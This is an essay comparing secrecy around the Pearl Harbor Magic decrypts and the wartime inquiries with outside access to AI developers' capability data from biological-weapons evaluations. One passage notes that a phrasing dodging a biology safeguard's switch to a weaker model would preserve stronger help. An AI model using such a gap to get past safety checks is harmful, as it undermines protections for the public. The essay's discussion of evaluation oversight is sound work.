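# Access to secret evidence in the Pearl Harbor inquiries and in frontier AI evaluation

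## What was secret in 1941 and what is secret in AI testing

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The attack killed 2,403 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. Seven official inquiries examined the attack between 1941 and 1945, and a joint committee of Congress then published its own report, *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946). The most important evidence was a set of decrypts, which are intercepted coded messages that American codebreakers had decoded. For most of those years, only a few people could see them.

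Companies that build advanced AI now also hold evidence that is hard to share. Before they release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon. These tests produce capability data, which includes the test questions, transcripts, scores and internal reports that show what a model can do. An outside evaluator, a person or body the developer does not employ, may want to check the developer's safety claims against that data, but some of it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Today's evaluators therefore face the same question as the Pearl Harbor investigators, which is whether anyone can check a claim when the evidence is too sensitive to share. Whether the 1940s offer a good precedent for restricting access to capability data depends partly on how similar the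 two kinds of secret are.

The Japanese decrypts were evidence about an enemy, while AI capability data is evidence about a product, held by the company that sells it. That company has a commercial reason to prefer one test result over another, and American codebreakers had no such reason when they translated Japanese cables. The contrast is only partial, because the inquiries also used the decrypts to judge whether the War and Navy Departments, which held them, had failed their commanders in Hawaii.

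### Magic and its limits

Magic was the American cover name for intelligence from decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Two small units in Washington, the Army's Signal Intelligence Service and the Navy's OP-20-G, produced it. Japan's foreign ministry sent its most important messages through a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple and used lesser codes, such as J-19, for other traffic. Army codebreakers worked out how the Purple machine operated and built their own version. Intercept stations sent the coded traffic to Washington. The two services pooled it there and decrypted it on alternate days, according to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a section of an official inquiry's findings. *Pearl Harbor* (2021), a short history from the US National Security Agency, gives a figure of about 25 messages a day for each service.

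Five men matter most to the later argument over who knew what. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet from Pearl Harbor, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii. In Washington, Admiral Harold Stark was Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. General George Marshall was Chief of Staff of the Army, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was the Army's civilian head. Stark, Marshall and Stimson received Magic. Frederick Parker, a former NSA officer, concluded from the surviving records in *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (2013) that Kimmel got nothing directly from Magic after July 1941. Kimmel instead received warnings written by Stark's office, some of them based on Magic.

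The readers in Washington could follow the failing negotiations from Japan's side. On 5 November 1941 the Navy translated an order from Tokyo telling its Washington embassy to get an agreement signed by the 25th. On 22 November the Army translated an extension to the 29th, which warned the ambassadors that after that date "things are automatically going to happen." Further messages ordered Japanese consulates to destroy their codes and confidential papers. Nearly all the Army and Navy experts who later testified said that such orders meant war. The last long message, in fourteen parts, broke off the talks, and Tokyo wanted it delivered at one o'clock Washington time on 7 December.

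None of this named Hawaii as a target. Tokyo had not told its ambassadors about the attack, so their cables could not describe it. The Japanese navy used separate codes, chiefly one the Americans called JN-25, and the Americans were not reading its current messages in any useful quantity. Parker counted 26,581 naval messages in JN-25 and four other systems that American stations intercepted between early September and 4 December 1941. Codebreakers worked through the surviving messages only in 1945 and 1946. They included reports of carrier exercises with modified torpedoes against anchored warships, and of preparations to refuel at sea, far from any Japanese base. Parker believed the US Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to this traffic instead of diplomatic messages.

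The congressional committee counted consular messages as Magic along with Purple messages, and many of the consular messages were about ships. NSA's history fairly describes Purple messages as having "contained no military information," but that description doesn't fit all of Magic. The best-known consular example is the "bomb plot" message, in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate for the precise positions of ships inside Pearl Harbor. According to *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, by the NSA historian Tom Johnson, American stations intercepted it in September, and the codebreakers, who gave consular traffic a low priority, read it in October. A related message of 15 November, which asked for ship reports at least twice a week, was translated on 3 December.

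The messages seem to have pointed to Pearl Harbor less clearly than Major General Charles Willoughby claimed. Willoughby, the intelligence chief of General Douglas MacArthur's Pacific command, swore in 1945 that the sequence would have led a competent officer "instantly to the inescapable conclusion" that Pearl Harbor was a target. But Tokyo was asking similar questions about Manila, Panama and the American west coast. William Friedman, the Army cryptologist whose unit broke Purple, also noted in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* that the British had owned a Purple machine since January 1941 and read other Japanese diplomatic codes, yet didn't foresee an attack on Hawaii either.

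The congressional committee declined to call the ship-position messages a bomb plot but held that Washington should have passed them to Hawaii, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor. Japanese officers whom the Americans questioned after the war did not list the consulate's berthing plan among the information the attackers had used. So Magic was strong evidence that war was near but weak evidence about where it would begin. An inquiry still needed Magic, because nobody could judge what Washington had failed to pass on without knowing what Washington had read.

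There was also a good case for hiding it. By 1944 the content of an old cable from Tokyo to Washington could do little harm, but Japan could do a lot to protect its messages if it learned that Americans could read them. Marshall explained the danger that September in a letter to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president. Decrypts had put American ships in the right place at the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway. The main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who was still reporting home in codes that the Pearl Harbor evidence would have exposed. Marshall also had an example of how easily such a source could be lost. Agents of the OSS, the wartime American intelligence service, had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attaché code worldwide, and more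 than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

### A test of help with biological weapons

An AI company testing whether its model could help make a biological weapon first defines how much help would be too much. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the system card (the published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

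Several kinds of test inform a judgment like this. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic divides them into expert red teaming, uplift trials and automated evaluations. In red teaming, specialists probe the model much as an attacker would and assess what they get. An uplift trial compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. An automated evaluation gives the model questions or tasks that a computer can grade.

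The research group Active Site ran a large uplift trial in public. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to do tasks that together resemble making a virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, explains that half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The formal paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core workflow, a difference well within chance. The team did see a positive trend for the AI group on the smaller steps.

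Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The team ran the trial because it was unclear how far such exam results carried over to a novice working in a laboratory, as one of its researchers explains in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The trial is a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025, but it still shows that a headline score can mislead badly. An outsider who sees the score without the test behind it cannot tell whether it is misleading.

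MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1 using published evidence. It observed that most of the finding depends on the model's failures in red teaming, where people judged its strategy, ideas and technical guidance. To check those judgments properly, a reviewer would want the transcripts, but these show experts working through weapons scenarios and are among the last things a company should publish.

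### What a leak would do, and to whom

"Too sensitive to share" covers at least six things in an AI company's files, and they are sensitive for different reasons.

The most serious loss would be the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company would lose its product, but the public would face the larger risk, and nobody could recall the copies. Evaluators can answer most questions about a test result without the weights, usually by sending the model prompts and reading its answers.

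If a model's answer in a transcript gives correct instructions for a hazardous laboratory step, a reader could follow them without any AI and harm other people. Redaction, the removal of passages before wider release, can help a good deal here. A company can cut the instructions and leave the question's topic, the grade and the expert's comments, but readers must then trust the expert who marked the missing passage as correct.

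Security weaknesses are dangerous until they are fixed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safeguard that switches users of its Fable 5 model to a less capable model after certain biology questions. A person who learned a wording that avoids the switch would keep getting the stronger model's help. Once the company fixes that weakness, most of the reason for keeping it secret is gone.

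Leaking test questions mainly makes the test less reliable. If the questions get into the next model's training data, by accident or otherwise, that model may score well from memory, and anyone who relies on the score will overestimate the model's ability. Some biology questions also reveal which steps would-be weapon makers find hard.

The remaining secrets are scores and trade secrets. An attacker could use a score to choose which model to try, but scores generally reveal little, and the company has the most to lose from a bad one. Trade secrets, such as training methods that internal reports mention in passing, are valuable to competitors, and the company and its shareholders bear the loss if they leak.

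A single internal report may contain everything on this list except the weights. When a company withholds the whole report and cites public safety, an outsider cannot tell whether it is withholding dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. The Army and Navy had a simpler problem, because nearly every decrypt was kept secret to protect the method behind it. They could still share some of the content without revealing the source. The Navy at times sent Kimmel paraphrases, and the congressional committee thought pertinent Magic should have reached the field commanders as estimates of that kind.

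### Custody, clearance and need to know

Custody is physical or technical control of evidence, including the power to produce, withhold or destroy it. In 1941 the Army and Navy had custody of Magic, and even a cabinet member did not share it. Officers carried the decrypts from office to office, and Johnson describes readers who had a few minutes with each one and then had to rely on memory. An AI company has similar custody of its capability data because the logs are on its servers. Lost test records are easier to replace now, since an evaluator with access to the same model can run the test again.

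Clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets of a given level. Need to know is the rule that a cleared person sees only what a task requires. The rule limits the damage a careless or disloyal reader can do, but it also gives great power to whoever defines the task. Parker writes that Magic normally stayed in Washington mainly to protect the source and to keep the evaluation of diplomatic material there. In Johnson's account, OP-20-G's chief drafted a warning for Kimmel based on the bomb plot message, and Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who ran naval war planning, blocked it over the objections of naval intelligence. Kimmel could not ask for a message that he did not know existed. The congressional committee accepted that tight restriction is often necessary but warned against carrying it so far that it damages the work. An outside evaluator of an AI model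 faces the same problem when the developer decides which files the evaluation requires.

In the strict sense, only governments classify information and grant clearances. An official with legal authority classifies information when he or she judges that its release would damage national security. The people entrusted with it must then keep it secret, and a person who leaks it may go to prison. Commercial information is confidential because its owner wants to keep it private, whether or not its release would harm the public. The owner usually protects it with a contract, such as a nondisclosure agreement, and can usually respond to a breach by suing, although outright theft of trade secrets can be a crime. The owner can also waive confidentiality at any time, either for everyone or only for friendly readers.

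Most capability data is confidential in this commercial sense, even when it poses a danger to the public. A government that tests a model may also classify its own results. Permission under one system does not carry over to the other. A top-secret clearance gives a scientist no right to read a company's transcripts, and an evaluator with contractual access to those transcripts has no right to read what a government has classified about the same model.

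## Who held the decrypts and which inquiries read them

The first official inquiry into Pearl Harbor discussed Magic but did not go into what the messages said or who had received them. By the autumn of 1944 two panels of senior officers had taken evidence on the decrypts, and an Army colonel had investigated how the War Department handled them. The first inquiry blamed the commanders in Hawaii, while the two later panels found fault in Washington. A lot else had changed between the inquiries, so access to the decrypts may not explain the difference.

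*Prior Investigations Concerning the Pearl Harbor Attack*, an appendix to the congressional committee's report, lists seven inquiries before the committee's own. Their records fill 9,754 printed pages, and the committee's report counts 318 witnesses and 469 exhibits. The list leaves out a short trip to Hawaii by Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, in the week after the attack.

The dates, mandates and appointments in the table below come from the appendix. Most of the information on access and findings comes from NSA's *The Investigations* (2021), which is useful on those points but unreliable on dates. It puts the end of the Roberts Commission in December 1942, eleven months too late, and dates the 1944 act of Congress to 13 July instead of 13 June.

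| Inquiry | Dates | Mandate | Who appointed it | Access to Magic | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts Commission | 18 Dec 1941 – 23 Jan 1942 | Establish the facts and any dereliction or error by Army or Navy personnel | President Roosevelt | Discussed it, without the details or the list of recipients | Kimmel and Short responsible, Washington not |
| Hart Inquiry | 12 Feb – 15 June 1944 | Record testimony before the war made witnesses unavailable | Navy Secretary Knox | Heard a naval officer who had worked with the decrypts; extent unclear | No verdict; it preserved testimony |
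| Army Pearl Harbor Board | 20 July – 20 Oct 1944 | Report the facts and make recommendations | The Army's Adjutant General, under an act of Congress | Last week only | Short at fault, but Marshall and his war plans chief had not kept him informed |
| Navy Court of Inquiry | 24 July – 19 Oct 1944 | Establish the facts and any offense or serious blame in the naval service | Navy Secretary Forrestal, under the same act | Full use | Kimmel cleared, Stark at fault |
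| Clarke Inquiry | 14–16 Sept 1944 and 13 July – 4 Aug 1945 | Examine how the Army handled certain Top Secret communications | The Army's intelligence chief, on Marshall's spoken orders | Magic was its subject | Testimony on handling, no general verdict on the attack |
| Clausen Investigation | 23 Nov 1944 – 12 Sept 1945 | Fill gaps in the Army Board's evidence | War Secretary Stimson | Yes; Clausen carried copies | New and revised testimony for Stimson |
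| Hewitt Inquiry | 14 May – 11 July 1945 | Collect evidence that Hart and the Navy Court had missed | Navy Secretary Forrestal | Yes, at least through the Navy Court's record | A report to Forrestal, who had already found errors in Hawaii and Washington |

So much of this happened in 1944 because of a legal deadline. Johnson explains that the government had until December 1943, two years after the attack, to try Kimmel and Short. Congress extended the deadline twice and told the Army and Navy to investigate. Hart's inquiry, by contrast, took place because naval officers who knew about the attack were leaving for dangerous assignments, and Knox wanted their testimony on paper in case they did not come back.

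### The story of General Russell's safe

In a popular version of the history, Brigadier General Henry Russell guarded the prewar decrypts and was the only man who knew the combination of the safe. In this version, no investigator before Major Henry Clausen, who started in November 1944, had clearance to see the most sensitive material. The usual citation is page 269 of *Pearl Harbor: Final Judgement*, which Clausen published with Bruce Lee in 1992.

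The claim undermines itself, because if Russell held the combination, an investigator before Clausen could open the safe. Russell was one of the three members of the Army Pearl Harbor Board (the appendix lists him as a major general).

The order creating the Board is dated 8 July 1944, more than two years after the Roberts Commission finished and about three weeks after Hart did, so custody arrangements for the Board's papers cannot explain what either of them saw. Colonel Carter Clarke began his inquiry that September, more than two months before Clausen, and the handling of Magic was one of the main subjects on which he took testimony. The Navy Court did not depend on an Army general for the Navy's own files.

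The Board's Top Secret report, printed among the exhibits of the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), gives a better idea of where the decrypts were. Its covering memo to Stimson describes evidence "in the possession of the Army Pearl Harbor Board," which means the Board as a whole. The report also quotes Russell questioning Captain Laurance Safford, a naval communications officer who had worked with the decrypts in 1941, about the missing and much disputed "winds" message. Russell was trying to work out how the Navy filed its intercepts. Safford explained that his section had kept two sets, one by serial number and one by date. He had asked naval colleagues to search again and the Army for a copy. Russell would not have needed Safford to explain the filing system if he had had sole control of the prewar decrypts.

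Clausen had been assistant recorder to the Army Board, so he was well placed to know where it kept its papers. The story may have started because Russell kept the Board's Magic material in a safe for a few weeks in 1944, but this is only a guess.

A memoir could fairly report that, but it would not show what other inquiries read. Clausen was also writing almost fifty years after his investigation, which looks more important if nobody before him had access to the decrypts.

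The Army Board worked for about twelve of its thirteen weeks without Magic evidence, and some witnesses hid what they knew until Clausen showed them copies of the decrypts. The Board's problem seems to have been more about who held the decrypts than about whether its members could be cleared to see them. Its three generals were presumably as trustworthy in July as in October, by which time they had the evidence.

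### What the Roberts Commission could not judge

Roosevelt created the Roberts Commission one day after Kimmel and Short lost their commands. Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts led it, and the other members were two admirals and two generals, three of them retired. The commission held secret hearings in Hawaii and then heard Washington's side from officials including Stimson and Knox, whose departments were under scrutiny. Johnson describes the proceedings as "extremely brief and exceedingly hostile" to the two commanders.

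The Roberts Commission's inquiry lasted only 36 days, but its record runs to 2,173 printed pages, against 1,397 for the Navy Court. A reader who judged the inquiry by the length of its record would not have noticed that the decrypts were missing.

The commission's report, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Japanese Attack upon Pearl Harbor*, says that the commission publicly asked anyone on Oahu with relevant knowledge to come forward, and a number of people did. A public appeal can find eyewitnesses to the attack, but it is a poor way to find a document that only a few offices in Washington know about. The report also describes the testimony on matters of fact as "substantially without contradiction," which offers limited reassurance because Kimmel and Short could hardly contradict anyone about messages they had never seen.

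It is unclear how much Magic the commissioners read. Safford told the Army Board that around 15 December 1941 the Navy's communications chief had ordered the important messages gathered into one file as evidence for the commission. Another officer assembled the file, and Safford checked it. He could not remember whether the file was ever returned. His testimony is good evidence that the Navy prepared a file, but it doesn't show that any commissioner read it.

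NSA's summary suggests that the list of recipients was the most important information the commission lacked. The commission was deciding whether Kimmel and Short had responded properly to what they knew, so it needed to know which messages had reached Hawaii, not just that Magic existed.

The job of Hart's inquiry two years later was to record testimony, so it did not settle the question, but it did hear a witness from the codebreaking side, Captain Safford. The Navy Department's transcript, *Captain Safford Testifies* (1944), dates his appearance to 29 April 1944, about three months before the Navy Court first met.

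### The Army Board's last week

The Army Board heard 151 witnesses and took its Magic evidence in the final week. In its Top Secret report, the Board used that evidence to strongly criticize the War Department.

The Board claimed that Washington knew by late November that war was imminent. Hawaii received only a small fraction of this information. The Board accepted that a department may sometimes be unable to share a secret with its commanders in the field, but argued that the department must then make the decision itself and send specific orders. Washington could have told Short to go to his highest alert without explaining why. It gave him neither the information nor the order, so the Board held it responsible, "wholly aside from" Short's failure to choose the right alert.

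Anyone who withholds evidence of a danger from the people who must act on it should make sure that someone who can see the evidence acts for them.

The decrypts also let the Board ask about particular decisions. On 3 December 1941 Colonel Rufus Bratton of Army intelligence learned that the Japanese were destroying their codes, and took this to mean war. He went to his chief, General Sherman Miles, and to General Leonard Gerow, who ran Army war planning. Gerow opposed any further warning to the overseas commands, and Miles felt he could not overrule him. Bratton then persuaded Miles to send a message telling the Army's intelligence officer in Hawaii to get the information from a naval codebreaker there. That officer later said he never received it. An inquiry that did not know about the intercepts would have had trouble asking Gerow why he refused.

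But the Board seems to have read too much into some of the decrypts. It wrote that Washington had "a reasonably complete disclosure of the Japanese plans and intentions," although the decrypts never named Hawaii as a target. It also wrote that Japan had set 29 November as the date for offensive military operations, but that date was Tokyo's deadline for the negotiations. Another Army witness, Colonel Otis Sadtler, told the Board that the intercepts had led him and his colleagues to expect a possible declaration of war on Sunday 30 November, a prediction he called a "dud." The Board probably could not learn in a week how often the decrypts had misled the people who read them every day.

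NSA calls the Board's criticism of Marshall and Gerow surprising and suggests that the Board may have criticized them because it downplayed the radio intercepts. The Top Secret report is evidence against this explanation, because it blames the War Department mainly on the basis of the intercepts.

Some of the Board's criticism did not depend on Magic. In *Critical Period*, a chapter of its general report, the Board concluded from letters and ordinary testimony that senior officials in both Washington and Hawaii had expected an air attack. Stimson told the Board that he "was not surprised," though Short testified that the attack was a complete surprise to him.

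### How the Navy Court used Magic

The Navy Court consisted of three retired admirals, Orin Murfin, Edward Kalbfus and Adolphus Andrews. It sat in Washington, San Francisco and Pearl Harbor over almost the same three months as the Army Board. According to NSA, the court made full use of Magic, and the Navy classified that part of the testimony.

Later accounts often say the court got the intercepts because Safford told Kimmel about them and Kimmel's lawyers pressed the Navy to produce them. This is plausible, since Safford had already testified to Hart and Kimmel had an obvious reason to want evidence of what Washington had kept from him. But neither the congressional appendix nor NSA's summary describes these events or gives the number of messages delivered, so any exact figure needs better support.

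The number would be worth knowing, because a court that reads forty messages chosen by one side's lawyers is in a weaker position than a court that can search the files. The selection might include every warning that Kimmel missed and leave out the routine traffic that made those warnings hard to recognize. The court could have made "full use" of the evidence it had even if that evidence was incomplete.

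The court completely cleared Kimmel and blamed Stark for not telling him enough about how critical the situation had become. The Magic decrypts are directly relevant to the finding against Stark because they show what he knew. Kimmel's defense also drew on evidence unrelated to codebreaking.

Much of that evidence is in the court's main report, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) also printed. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, warned Washington that he had no planes for distant reconnaissance. In October 1941 he reported that the only ship his local defense force had gained in the past year, apart from vessels for tending harbor nets, was an old gunboat with negligible firepower. Stark's office replied on 25 November that it had no additional planes to send. The court also found that Kimmel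 and Short were on good terms and kept each other adequately informed.

Some of the ordinary evidence did not help Kimmel. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had warned that a war with Japan might begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor, and he put air bombing first on his list of dangers. Kimmel received a copy. The court therefore had to weigh this general warning against the specific intelligence Kimmel did not have, a judgment that access to Magic could not settle.

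### Why access alone does not explain the findings

In outline, the Roberts Commission lacked the details of the Magic decrypts and blamed the commanders in Hawaii, while the Navy Court had those details and cleared Kimmel. The inquiries also differed in other ways, so the contrast is weaker evidence that access changes verdicts than it would otherwise be.

But the inquiries had different mandates. The Navy Court could assign blame only within the naval service, so it could not rule on Short or Marshall, and it naturally asked how responsibility divided between Kimmel and his naval superiors. The Army Board concentrated on the War Department's side. Roberts had a wider mandate, covering Army and Navy personnel anywhere. He could have blamed Marshall or Stark, so his mandate cannot explain why he exonerated them.

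The choice of members may also have affected the findings. According to Clausen, Marshall had earlier removed all three of the Army Board's generals from commands, which would have given them a motive to criticize him. The Navy Court's retired admirals had less to fear from the Navy Department than officers still hoping for promotion, although they may also have sympathized with a fellow admiral. None of this proves bias, but different members could have reached different findings from the same evidence.

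The inquiries also differed in timing. Roberts reported less than seven weeks after the attack, when the administration wanted to settle the matter and get on with the war. The 1944 panels had about three months each and much more hindsight. They also worked during a presidential election in which Republicans were accusing the administration of a cover-up, though it is hard to say which way this influenced them.

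People who had the same Magic evidence disagreed, which is the best evidence against crediting access alone for the inquiries' findings. The Navy's chief legal officer reviewed the court's record in November 1944 and thought it speculative to connect Stark's failure with the disaster. James Forrestal, who had become Secretary of the Navy in 1944, reviewed the evidence from Hart and the Navy Court and found errors of judgment at both Pearl Harbor and Washington. He stated this finding in his order appointing Admiral Kent Hewitt, before Hewitt had heard any witnesses. The congressional committee later had the decrypts too, and both its majority and its minority held Kimmel and Short partly responsible.

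The Army Board, the Navy Court, Forrestal and the congressional committee all had Magic evidence and all found fault in Washington. The Roberts Commission, which did not have the details of Magic, found none there. The decrypts showed what officials had known and not passed on, so access to them probably made it much harder to clear Washington. Access helped much less in settling whether Kimmel should have been better prepared with the warnings he had.

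A fairer test would have had one panel report twice, once before it saw the decrypts and once after. The Army Board could have done this in October 1944, but it wrote its reports only after it had received the Magic evidence. An outside evaluator of an AI model could do it with little extra work by writing down a judgment from the public evidence before opening the company's files, then recording what changed.

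## Clearance and the testimony of witnesses

Major General Sherman Miles, who ran Army intelligence in 1941, testified under oath to the Army Pearl Harbor Board on 8 August 1944. Few people knew more about who had read the decrypted messages before the attack, but he told the Board nothing about them. A year later he explained why in an affidavit, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack printed with Clausen's report. Before Miles testified, Carter Clarke and another intelligence officer had brought him an instruction from Marshall not to tell the Board about the messages, or even that such a source had existed before the attack.

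A witness can usually protect a secret by declining to answer, and the questioner at least learns which subject the witness will not discuss. Miles could not decline without revealing that there was something to hide. He had sworn to tell the truth but had orders to leave out the most important part, so he avoided the subject altogether.

The Board's three generals already knew about Magic. Marshall swore that in a 57-minute closed session on 7 August, the day before Miles appeared, he had told them that the Army had been decrypting Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack. But officers like Miles got permission to discuss the details only after the Navy's Magic papers had started to come out before the Navy Court. On 29 September Marshall told the Board that Colonel Bratton was available to testify about them. For about seven weeks, then, the generals knew the secret but the witnesses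 had no permission to discuss it with them. Somebody needed to withdraw the order to Miles, because more clearances for the Board would not have helped.

### How Clausen questioned his witnesses

In his first written order for the Clausen investigation, on 23 November 1944, Stimson told the Army's intelligence chief to open his secret and top secret records to Clausen and to have his officers answer Clausen's questions fully and volunteer anything relevant. Clausen could have copies of any paper he needed, "any present directives to the contrary notwithstanding." In February 1945 Stimson sent a similar order to all Army personnel concerned. He also asked Forrestal for access to Navy witnesses and files, and Forrestal agreed on the understanding that Clausen would investigate only the Army's part in the disaster.

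Clausen got his decrypts from Clarke. According to his memoir, *Pearl Harbor: Final Judgement*, he had never seen them while serving as the Army Board's assistant recorder. After telling Clausen that he had checked with "a higher authority," Clarke sat him at a portable desk with the files for several hours and had copies made of every message the Board had seen. Kirkus Reviews (1992) gives the number of messages as 40 and describes a pouch that would destroy its contents if anyone opened it without authorization. Clausen's travel orders named him a "special official courier" and allowed him ten extra pounds of baggage for official documents.

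According to the memoir, the Board's records were by then in an office with a steel door, and only Clausen and a colonel named Hughes had the combination. If Russell ever had sole control of a safe full of decrypts, he seems to have lost that control by late November.

At first, Clausen did not rely on the decrypts. On 9 January 1945 he interviewed Brigadier General Kendall Fielder, who had been Short's intelligence officer in Hawaii. Clausen told him he had arranged "clearances" with the Army's intelligence chief that allowed Fielder to answer everything. Clausen's note of the interview doesn't mention showing him any decrypts. Fielder still said he had known the Navy was breaking Japanese codes, because people "talked about [it] in whispers." On many other points, he said he would need to see the files in Hawaii.

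By February Clausen was handing witnesses a set of decrypts labelled Top Secret Exhibit B. Each witness read them and wrote his initials and the date on the back of the ones he recognized. Captain Joseph Rochefort, who had led the Navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, initialed five. Clausen then took each witness's affidavit, which began by recording the oath and usually a warning that top secrecy was required. Some early affidavits also recorded that Clausen had reminded the witness of his right to remain silent.

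Clausen at least sometimes wrote the first draft of a witness's statement himself. His draft for Rochefort described a distinct memory of passing certain information to Fielder. In the version Rochefort signed, he no longer claims a distinct memory, and he qualifies his account of telling Fielder one of the items with "to the best of my knowledge and recollection." This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a witness could weaken what Clausen had written for him.

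Clausen traveled more than 55,000 miles and interviewed 92 people. Forty-three gave affidavits and seven gave signed statements. He needed their memories because officers had burned most of the distributed copies in 1941, along with the receipts that would have shown who had read what.

### Did the decrypts make witnesses tell the truth?

According to Clausen, witnesses lied to him until he produced the decrypts. Lee, in *Who's Really Responsible for the Attacks on Pearl Harbor?*, adds that senior officers of both services had been ordered to testify falsely to Congress, and that they retracted their testimony when Clausen "refreshed their memories" with the Magic papers. Lee must be mistaken about Congress, because the joint committee held its first hearing in November 1945, two months after Clausen had finished. The order to Miles was about the Army Board.

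Miles is the best example for Clausen's side. In 1944 he told the Board nothing about Magic, but in August 1945 he listed the serial numbers of twenty messages he remembered. He thought he had probably seen nearly all the others before the attack, because his officers would have made sure of it, but he said they no longer meant anything to him. Still, he said he had left Magic out of his earlier testimony because he was under orders. He could talk once the order no longer applied, and the decrypts then helped him to be specific.

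Bratton's case is quite different, and it mattered more. He had told the Army Board that on the night of 6 December 1941 he delivered most of Japan's final message to the offices of Marshall, Gerow and Miles. If that was right, Marshall's office had the message about twelve hours before Marshall says he saw it. In Paris on 27 July 1945, Bratton swore that his only delivery that night was to the duty officer at the State Department. (Stimson later described this correction in public without naming the officer, but the details match.)

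Bratton had already talked about Magic to the Board, so the decrypts can't have freed him to speak. He had not seen the other testimony in 1944, but Clausen showed him statements from ten other people, including Gerow, who denied receiving any of the message before the morning. Bratton wrote that Clausen's visit had refreshed his memory "in several ways and respects" and that the new affidavit should take precedence over anything he had said before.

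Bratton's memory may have improved, but his new account still conflicted with that of his own assistant, Colonel Carlisle Dusenbury. Dusenbury swore that Bratton went home at about nine, when half the message was in, and that he himself waited until midnight for the rest and delivered nothing until morning. Bratton swore that thirteen of the fourteen parts were in by ten, when he told Dusenbury to take a set to Marshall's house on the way home. One of them was wrong about who was supposed to get the message to Marshall, and the affidavits don't show which.

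Colonel Otis Sadtler had told the Board that on 5 December 1941 he urged Gerow and another officer, Walter Bedell Smith, to send Hawaii a further warning. Clausen showed him sworn statements from the two men, both lieutenant generals by 1945. Neither remembered such a conversation, and Gerow thought Sadtler was mistaken. In his affidavit, Sadtler repeated that the conversations had taken place, but then called the generals' comments "correct statements of fact." It is hard to see how he could have believed both. Reading the statements may have corrected his memory, or he may have decided not to press the point against two men who outranked him.

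The claim that witnesses lied until they saw the decrypts seems too simple, at least for these three. Miles changed his testimony because he had received permission to discuss the decrypts. Bratton changed his after reading other people's sworn statements, which is a much less reliable way of getting at the truth.

### Reasons to be careful with Clausen

Clausen worked for Stimson, whose department was the subject of the inquiry and who had himself received Magic in 1941. In August 1945 Stimson used Clausen's evidence in a public statement rejecting the Army Board's criticism of Marshall, and wrote that he had "not the slightest doubt" that he was right. Clausen's memoir calls Stimson "one of the greatest men of the war" and shows that Clausen suspected the Board was wrong about Marshall before he began his own investigation.

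The foreword to *Pearl Harbor: The Story of the Secret War* (1947), by the journalist George Morgenstern, objects that nobody could guarantee impartiality when "men who were in the position of defendants" were investigating themselves. Morgenstern fiercely opposed Roosevelt, and much of his book argues that the administration wanted the war, but the objection holds regardless of his politics or that argument.

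It also applies to Clarke. He passed on the order that silenced Miles, ran his own inquiry into how the Army had handled Magic, and then supplied the copies that Clausen showed to witnesses. Clausen writes that he suspected Clarke of involvement in whatever had gone wrong with the Board. He nevertheless depended on Clarke for the evidence, and the set contained the messages that the Board had already seen. (He did look further at least once. He showed Miles summaries of two messages that were missing from the set, and Miles could not explain why.)

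Neither Short nor Safford is among the fifty people who gave Clausen affidavits or signed statements. Stimson concluded from the new evidence that Short had learned from his own staff before the attack that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. One of those staff officers, Colonel George Bicknell, swore that he reported the burning of papers at a staff meeting on 6 December. He placed Short's chief of staff at the meeting but did not mention Short. The obvious next step was to ask Short what he had heard. Clausen did ask several witnesses to comment on Safford's testimony about the "winds" message.

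The memoir is weaker evidence than the affidavits. Clausen recreates whole conversations from nearly fifty years earlier. He also gives the Navy Court's dates for the Army Board, even though he worked for the Board. Reviewers mostly liked the book. Lieutenant Colonel John Siemietkowski, an Army lawyer, recommended it to his colleagues and compared it to a legal novel, though he said it had shortcomings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pearl Harbor's `Secret' Story Finally Told* called it "essential history." But the same review says the Americans had broken Japan's military codes as well as its diplomatic ones before the attack. Two Army codebreakers, Harold Doud and Frank Rowlett, told Clausen under oath that they could not read the codes the Japanese army was using at the time.

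Clausen's material is still useful. The affidavits are signed and dated, and often detailed enough to check one witness against another. Such checks reveal the disagreement between Bratton and Dusenbury. The affidavits are best read as statements taken by an able lawyer for one of the parties.

### Marshall's letters to Dewey

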